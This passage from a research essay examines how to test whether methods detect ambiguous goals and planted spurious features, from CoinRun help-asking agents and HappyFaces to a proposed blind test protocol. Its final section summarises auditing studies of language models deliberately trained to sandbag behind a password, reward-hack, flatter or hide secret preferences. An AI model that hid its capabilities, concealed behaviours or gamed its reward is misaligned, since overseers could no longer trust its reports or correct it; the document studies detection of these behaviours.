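To find out how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues also used levels with moved coins to train two policies that decide when to ask for help. They call these policies "skylines" and stress that they are theoretical upper limits, since a real user wouldn't have access to the test levels. Both did much better than the seven rules and random asking, and even better than the expert playing alone.

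The two skylines asked in very different situations:

| Input to the skyline | Steps with a request, coin present | Steps with a request, coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's internal representation | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The skyline given the raw image had learned to ask for help near the coin, while the one given only the agent's internal representation tended to ask near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's representation doesn't capture the coin, which would explain why rules based on its internal state can't respond to a moved coin in time.

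This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The second skyline may have ignored information about the coin because asking near ledges already worked well. Training a simple classifier to predict from the representation whether a coin is visible would be a more direct test. Langosco and colleagues' critic supports the explanation, since the coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. But even after training only on levels with the coin at the end, their agents missed the coin less often than expected if it had been invisible, so it may have influenced them weakly.

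If Trinh and colleagues are right, no threshold on the agent's internal state can solve the problem, because the two situations it would have to tell apart look the same to the agent. A designer could add a coin detector, but that would build the designer's knowledge of what matters into the agent, just as listing lava as a feature does for the robot.

### Tuning without the test levels

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) followed their mentor experiments with a benchmark of 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks. They called the agent a novice and trained a separate policy to decide at each step whether the novice or an expert should act. They subtracted a penalty from the score for each step the expert took, and varied the penalty from zero to a value at which leaving the whole task to the expert scored about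 zero.

The policy has to be ready before the novice meets the expert or the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues therefore tune it in a simulation that uses only the training tasks:

| Role | In the real test | In the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | New tasks | Training tasks |
| Expert | A policy that is good at the new tasks | The novice |
| Agent that needs help | The novice | A weaker novice with less training |

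For rules based on the novice's confidence, they first let the weaker novice play in the training environment and record its confidence. They take 11 candidate thresholds from these records, at every tenth percentile from 0 to 100. Without using any experience of the test tasks, they then keep the threshold that earns the highest average reward in the simulation.

Danesh and colleagues still use some knowledge of the test. They want the weaker novice to do about as badly in training as the real novice does in the test, so they need to know the real novice's average test score. They acknowledge this and call it "a minimal and reasonable assumption". In practice, they accept a weaker novice if it earns no more than half the real novice's training score and no more than five times the real novice's test score. The test score therefore affects the decision only if it is below a tenth of the training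 score, so the rule uses little information about the test.

It matters more that Danesh and colleagues excluded environments where they couldn't build a suitable weaker novice. They report that the simulation worked poorly in many of them. Their findings therefore apply to environments where this kind of simulation has a reasonable chance of working. *YRC-Bench*, a revised version of the paper, describes the task as unsupervised, meaning that the agent doesn't interact with the expert during training. Like Aligned AI's claim about rewards, this description covers only one kind of information.

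In the remaining 19 environments, the researchers compared thresholds tuned in the simulation with thresholds tuned under the true test conditions. Tuning under the true conditions helped very little in most environments, but it helped notably on CoinRun and a game called Bossfight. No method came first in more than three environments. A policy that asked for help at random, at a rate tuned in the simulation, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments.

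This benchmark trains the novice on easy CoinRun levels and tests it on hard ones without moving the coin, so the CoinRun result isn't evidence about ambiguous goals. A novice that struggles on a harder level needs help even if its goal is clear.

The simulation would probably be a poor guide if the coin did move. A weaker novice makes mistakes because it is less skilled, and it may have low confidence when it makes them. An agent that has learned to go right can be both skilled and confident when it runs past the coin. To simulate that failure on training tasks, the designers would have to give the weaker novice a wrong goal, and they would need to know which one.

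### Novelty mistaken for ambiguity

An agent can also ask for help at the right time without detecting the ambiguity. A coin in the middle of a level is both ambiguous and unfamiliar, and an anomaly detector responds only to the unfamiliarity.

Suppose a detector gives each CoinRun level a single novelty score, and the scores for each kind of level are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. Ordinary levels average 50 and levels with a moved coin average 70. The designers also have two kinds of levels that are novel in harmless ways, with the coin still at the end. Levels with an unfamiliar flower in the middle average 70, and levels with a repainted background average 80.

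If the designers see only ordinary levels, they might set the threshold at the 99th percentile, or 73.3, so that the agent rarely asks its supervisor for help. If they also use levels with moved coins, they can look for the threshold that best separates the two kinds of level, which is 60.

| Kind of level | Do the goals conflict? | Agent asks, threshold 73.3 | Agent asks, threshold 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
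| Ordinary | No | 1% | 16% |
| Moved coin | Yes | 37% | 84% |
| Flower in the middle | No | 37% | 84% |
| Repainted background | No | 75% | 98% |

With the tuned threshold, the agent asks for help on 84% of levels with a moved coin and stays silent on 84% of ordinary ones. If the designers report only these two results, the agent seems to detect conflicts between goals quite well. With the threshold set from ordinary levels, the same detector would be right on 68% of these levels. The improvement comes entirely from the designers' knowledge of which levels have moved coins.

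The false alarms on harmless levels show that the detector responds to harmless changes as well as real conflicts. The agent asks about a flower as often as about a moved coin, and more often about new paint. If all four kinds of level were equally common, only 30% of its questions would concern a real conflict, compared with 25% if it asked at random.

Whether these false alarms are a problem depends on the purpose. A cautious robot might be right to ask about anything unfamiliar if asking takes little time or effort. But asking would then show only that the robot had detected something new, not that it had found two goals that fit its training. The supervisor may also learn little from the request itself. Trinh and colleagues' agent only hands over control for one step, while Aligned AI's agent shows the supervisor an image for each candidate goal.

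Harmless levels would not catch every kind of tuning. Designers could try several detectors on levels with moved coins and keep one that reacts to coins but ignores flowers and paint. This would remove the false alarms without teaching the agent anything about goals. Trinh and colleagues' raw-image skyline shows how well this can work, since training on moved coins led it to ask for help only when a coin was present.

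As with steered classifiers, a test on a different conflict could reveal this kind of tuning. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward leaves open whether colour or shape matters, so an agent that detects ambiguous goals should ask for help here too. If designers chose a detector because it reacted to coins, there would be no particular reason to expect it to react in this maze.

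## When is it fair to use what the designer knows, and how can a test keep the rest out?

No system could find the intended feature without some prior assumptions, because the source labels fit the animal rule, the background rule and countless stranger rules. Two impossibility theorems establish something similar for related problems. They show that a method needs some assumptions, but not that it needs information about the specific planted feature, such as grass, so they don't justify every use of prior knowledge.

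### Two impossibility results

In unsupervised disentanglement, a method tries to recover from unlabelled images the separate factors that produced them, such as an object's size and position. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible without assumptions about both the method and the data. Their theorem assumes at least two factors that vary continuously and independently of each other, and a method that sees only the images. There are then infinitely many ways to turn the factors into new ones with exactly the same distribution, although each new factor depends on all the old ones.

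For example, suppose size s and position t are independent standard normal variables. Then the mixtures (s + t)/√2 and (s − t)/√2 are also independent standard normal variables. Either pair could have produced the same images with the same frequencies, so collecting more images wouldn't show which pair did.

The cow-and-camel problem doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because animal and background take only two values each and the source photographs have labels. But suppose animal and background are balanced and independent in the target data. Then they match in half the photographs, and whether they match is independent of the animal, so unlabelled photographs alone can't show whether the second feature is the background or whether animal and background match.

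Whether the animal matches its background can't explain the source labels, because it is the same in every source photograph. Four rules that use only animal and background still fit: follow the animal, follow the background, answer "camel" only if both point to a camel, or answer "camel" if either does. Of these, only the animal and background rules are independent of each other on the target data. A general assumption of independence, such as the one behind DivDis, can therefore single out both rules without anyone naming the background as a feature. The assumption may be false for a particular dataset, and real networks can also use other features, but it doesn't depend on knowing which feature the experimenters planted.

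The second theorem is about inferring what people want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split a person's behaviour into a reward function R, which describes the person's goals, and a planner p, which turns those goals into actions. They assume that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation and that the planner could be anything. Every possible reward function can then be paired with some planner that produces the observed behaviour.

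A farmer always leads his cows from sand to grass. He may want them on grass and act sensibly, want them on sand and always do the opposite of what he wants, or not care and move them out of habit. An AI system that tries to help him can't tell which is true by watching him for longer. Whatever it does, under some reward function its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

The simplest explanation of the farmer's behaviour may not be the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Once a program contains the farmer's behaviour, a few more instructions can turn it into any of several absurd explanations, such as a planner that ignores all goals. Reversing both the goals and the planner also adds very little length. A realistic account of a person's biases is probably longer, though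 Armstrong and Mindermann argue this only informally and present it as a conjecture. The results also depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, since a language can be designed to make any chosen explanation short.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. These can be very general. For example, the assumption that people usually act to get what they want rules out the contrary farmer, whether he cares about grass, shade or distance from the road. The farmer's case is also harder than the planted-feature problem, where one labelled photograph of a cow on sand is enough to tell the two rules apart.

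Neither theorem therefore justifies using knowledge of one planted feature. Locatello and colleagues ask researchers to state what their methods assume and what supervision they use, and warn that tuning on true labels can substantially bias a study. They also object to fixing a set of settings in advance and then showing that one of them works with one random seed. Such a result shows that a good model exists but doesn't help a practitioner find it.

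### HappyFaces

Aligned AI also built a benchmark called HappyFaces for this kind of ambiguity. Each image shows a face that is smiling or not, with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. In the labelled images, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" and every other face has "SAD". The unlabelled images include all four combinations. An algorithm has to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word, and may not use information about which combination an unlabelled image shows.

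Labelled validation images, with equal numbers of each combination, show how well both classifiers work. Aligned AI also held back a similar test set. It chose to measure success by the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers exceed 90% accuracy and by the average performance at mix rates from 0% to 30%. When the benchmark came out, the best performance was 92.5% at a mix rate of 10%, and the average over the range was 90.3%. Two classifiers that both read the word would score 75%. The range excludes 50%, where DivDis works best, but low mix rates are also a more realistic test of whether a method can find rare conflicts.

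The hidden test set protects against selecting a method that scored well by luck. It doesn't prevent steering, because everyone who enters knows what the two features are and can tune on the labelled validation images. Someone who wanted to run a hackathon with the benchmark asked how to stop participants from cropping the images to show one classifier only the face and the other only the word. The suggestion was to ask them not to cheat. Cropping would probably score very well and needs no extra labels, but the person who chose the crops would have resolved the ambiguity, rather than the method.

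Another reader objected that HappyFaces measures clustering. A method could sort the unlabelled images into four clusters and use the labelled images to recognize the two clusters in which face and word match. It could then combine the four clusters in two ways to get both classifiers. The reader didn't expect this simple version to win, but the objection seems right about what the benchmark rewards. Clustering is fair in itself, but choosing four clusters requires knowing that there are two features with two values each. If some people also wore glasses, there would be eight clusters. HappyFaces also contains no unambiguous tasks, so an algorithm that always returns two different classifiers can never raise a false alarm.

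### Would the knowledge exist for an unnoticed feature?

The discussion of HappyFaces also produced a good argument for using designers' knowledge. One reader agreed that using it would be cheating on a benchmark of general ability, but would prefer to buy a safety product that contained a lot of knowledge about its field. Aligned AI agreed that companies should employ engineers with such knowledge, but it intended HappyFaces to model an automatic tool that helps those engineers when features that used to occur together separate unexpectedly.

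This suggests asking, for any piece of prior knowledge, whether the designers would have it if nobody had noticed the feature. Engineers who have seen words on their photographs should crop them out, but if they had missed the words, they would have had no reason to crop anything. Cropping is therefore fair in a product that has to deal with captions, but it is not evidence that a method can discover them.

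Lee and colleagues point out that competing methods also use labelled target data. This supports comparing the methods, but not claiming that any of them can do without the labels. The 16 target labels that DivDis uses to choose a head can also be fair because a person labelling random target photographs only has to tell a cow from a camel, and could do so without noticing the background. How much the labels help depends on the mix rate. At a rate of 1%, the chance that 16 random photographs include any conflict is 15%.

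ACE's lower bound on the mix rate is an explicit assumption, so readers can check it and users can change it, but users aren't told what the right value is. Using one bound for every task would be a fair guess about an unnoticed feature, but matching the bound to each planted mix rate would not. ACE's remaining oracle choices would not be fair guesses either.

| Knowledge | Would designers have it for an unnoticed feature? |
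|---|---|
| Class labels for random target photographs | Yes |
| Group labels for the background | No, because annotators must know which feature to record |
| A general-purpose pretrained network | Yes, if they chose it before seeing results on the planted feature |
| Equal numbers of X-rays with and without a drain | No |
| One lower bound on the mix rate for all tasks | Yes, as a guess |
| A lower bound matched to the planted mix rate | No |
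| Tampering makes bad outcomes look good, never the reverse | Yes, because it follows from the purpose of tampering |
| The number of planted features | No |

### A cleaner protocol

Experimenters can't forget which feature they planted, so different people should plant the features and build the system. A test could work as follows:

1. A planting team creates ambiguous tasks and a detection team builds a system to recognize them. A referee keeps the answers and passes material between the teams.
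2. The detection team receives development tasks with full answers and can tune its system on them as much as it likes.
3. The detection team gives the referee a frozen system, including the pretrained network, the number of heads, all settings and the alarm threshold. It also writes down what output will count as detection.
4. The planting team supplies test tasks with different kinds of features. If the development features were parts of the scenery, the test features might be blur or brightness.
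5. The planting team adds control tasks. In some, the feature is present but doesn't match the label in the source data. In others, the target photographs differ in a harmless way.
6. The mix rate varies between test tasks, and the detection team doesn't know the rates.
7. The system gives its verdict on each task before it receives any target labels. It can then request labels, and the referee records every request.
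8. The referee publishes all the results, together with the number of target labels and queries. The test features can then serve only as development features in later studies.

The fourth step matters because good settings may not carry over to new problems. Locatello and colleagues used true labels to choose settings for disentanglement methods and compared the result with a randomly chosen model. With the same dataset and measure but a new random seed, the chosen settings did at least as well as the random model in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when both the dataset and the measure were different.

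Settings transferred well between a dataset of simple shapes and a copy with random colours. If the test features resembled the development features this closely, tuning would seem to help more than it would with a feature nobody had noticed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz raise the same issue about a proposal to choose settings on an external dataset, which they consider valid only if the datasets are sufficiently related.

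Random seeds cause a similar problem. In the disentanglement experiments, the method explained 37% of the variation in scores, the method and its setting together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest. The referee should run the frozen system with several seeds and report all the results, since a user without labels couldn't pick the best seed.

Control tasks are hard to build. A planting team can make sure that the source labels show whether its own feature determines the label, but photographs always contain other features that might match the label, so an alarm on a control task may be correct. It would help to build both kinds of task from similar photographs and compare how often the system raises an alarm on each, instead of counting every alarm on a control as a mistake.

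The detection team also gets no answers about the test features until it can no longer change the system. The protocol doesn't rely on a reusable holdout, which would limit lucky results but wouldn't stop the team from steering the system toward those features.

### What six test features can show

Suppose the planting team thinks of 12 features that could match the label in photographs of cows and camels. It uses six for development: the ground, a fence, a water trough, trees, a person and a second animal. It keeps the other six for testing: blur, brightness, camera height, image compression, a date stamp and a colour cast. It also builds six control tasks for the test.

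Development results can't count as evidence, even with six features. Suppose a useless detector raises an alarm on a random half of all tasks. If the detection team tries 20 independent settings, there is a 90% chance that at least one will flag five or six of the six ambiguous development tasks. Once frozen, that setting will flag three of the six test features on average.

Suppose a better system flags five of the six ambiguous test tasks and one of the six controls. If the six alarms had fallen at random on the 12 tasks, the chance of a result at least this good would have been 4%. This is reasonable evidence that the system responds to something about ambiguous tasks.

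Detecting five features out of six is very weak evidence about how reliable the system is. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 99.6% for its detection rate and from 0.4% to 64% for its false-alarm rate. Even detecting all six would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 54%. The next table shows how the interval for the detection rate narrows if the system keeps detecting five out of every six features.

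| Test features | Detected | 95% interval for the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 36% to 99.6% |
| 12 | 10 | 52% to 98% |
| 30 | 25 | 65% to 94% |
| 60 | 50 | 71% to 92% |

Six features are also too few to rank methods. Suppose a rival flags only three features, all among the five that the first system flagged. The two systems then differ on two features, and if they were equally good, both differences would favour the first system a quarter of the time.

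More photographs or random seeds would give a precise estimate of how well the system detects blur, but they wouldn't show how well it detects a seventh feature. Testing each feature at mix rates of 2%, 10% and 50% would give 18 results, but these would still cover only six features. Varying the rate would still be worthwhile, because with only one mix rate per feature, nobody could tell whether the system missed blur because of the blur or because conflicts were rare.

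The six features are the ones a single team happened to think of, but the intervals also treat them as a random sample of all features that might cause trouble, so the real uncertainty is greater than the intervals show.

### Blind tests of hidden behaviour

The closest blind tests come from alignment auditing, in which investigators look for a behaviour that somebody has deliberately trained into a language model. These audits examine a finished model, so they don't test whether a learning system notices ambiguity, but they do keep the people who plant the behaviour separate from the people who look for it.

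Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early game of this kind in 2025. The hidden objective was reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the way a model earns its reward. Three of the four blinded teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The result is encouraging, but we can infer little from one model and one objective about how often auditors would succeed with others.

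In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) added harmless models to test for false alarms. A model sandbags when it hides how capable it is. A red team trained five models, two of which did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a kind of password. A blue team had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

The blue team didn't know how the red team had trained the models or which original models it had started from, and it was not allowed to compare the five models. It had one weak model that it knew was harmless. The red team could give any model distracting habits, and it chose some that it had seen set off lie detectors in other models. A referee enforced the rules, and both teams first played a trial game to look for gaps in the information barriers.

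In the first phase, the blue team could read transcripts, change prompts and examine the models' internal activations. In the second, it could also train the models. The table shows how likely the team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | What the red team had done | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags only on hacking tests, uses double negatives | 93% | 49% |
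| Baobab | Harmless, uses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless, a small model padded with layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right in phase one and two in phase two. It even named Cedar as the only model safe to deploy. Taylor and colleagues describe both results as worse than chance, but five models are too few to show this. Flipping a coin for each model would get at most one right 19% of the time.

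If the red team had supplied only Cedar and Oak, the blue team would have caught one of two in phase one, which might have looked like partial success. Including the three harmless models made it clear that the blue team was suspicious of almost everything.

The game also shows how much work blinding takes. The blue team had 240 person-hours for the final game and still ran out of time. It never trained Yew, and it never trained any model on the hacking tests. Later analysis suggested that this training would probably have cleared Yew and caught Oak, but by then the researchers knew the answers. Taylor and colleagues therefore don't treat success after the game as strong evidence that the blue team could have won. With only one blue team, they also can't separate the quality of a technique from the skill of the people who used it. The same people can't play again once they know the answers.

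Sheshadri and colleagues made the game repeatable by replacing the human investigators with an AI agent. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, starting each time without knowing the behaviour. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool.

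The agent was blind, but the people who built its tools were not, because they developed them on 12 models that covered six of the 14 behaviours. They disclose this, but their results cover all 14. One of their two main examples, scepticism about AI regulation, comes from the development set. On one model with this behaviour, a tool that reads the model's internal features raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. The other example is better evidence because the behaviour was not in the development set. A model gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic, and one of the tools helped the agent discover this in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the model's training.

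The tools' effect also depended on how the researchers had trained the models to keep their secrets. All 12 development models had learned this by imitating suitable answers. Among models that had learned it this way and had picked up their behaviour from written documents, tools that use a model's internals raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. The same tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models that had learned secrecy from examples of both good and bad answers, a method not used for any development model. We would expect this difference if the builders had fitted the tools to the development models, but the second group was also harder to audit in general, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the fitting mattered.

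The scoring was also generous. The agent could make ten guesses about each model and needed only one to be correct. The scoring didn't penalize wrong guesses, and every model had a hidden behaviour, so the success rate doesn't measure false alarms. A planted-feature test would have the same weakness if a system could list ten possible ambiguities for every task.

Even strict blinding hides only some of the designers' knowledge. Taylor and colleagues' blue team knew that it was looking for sandbagging, and a detection team would know that some of its tasks contain a planted feature. If the team also knew that half of the tasks contained one, it could have the system flag the half that looked most suspicious. The referee can prevent this by varying the share of control tasks without announcing it. The limits of the planting team's imagination are harder to overcome, because the team can plant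 only features that somebody has already thought of.
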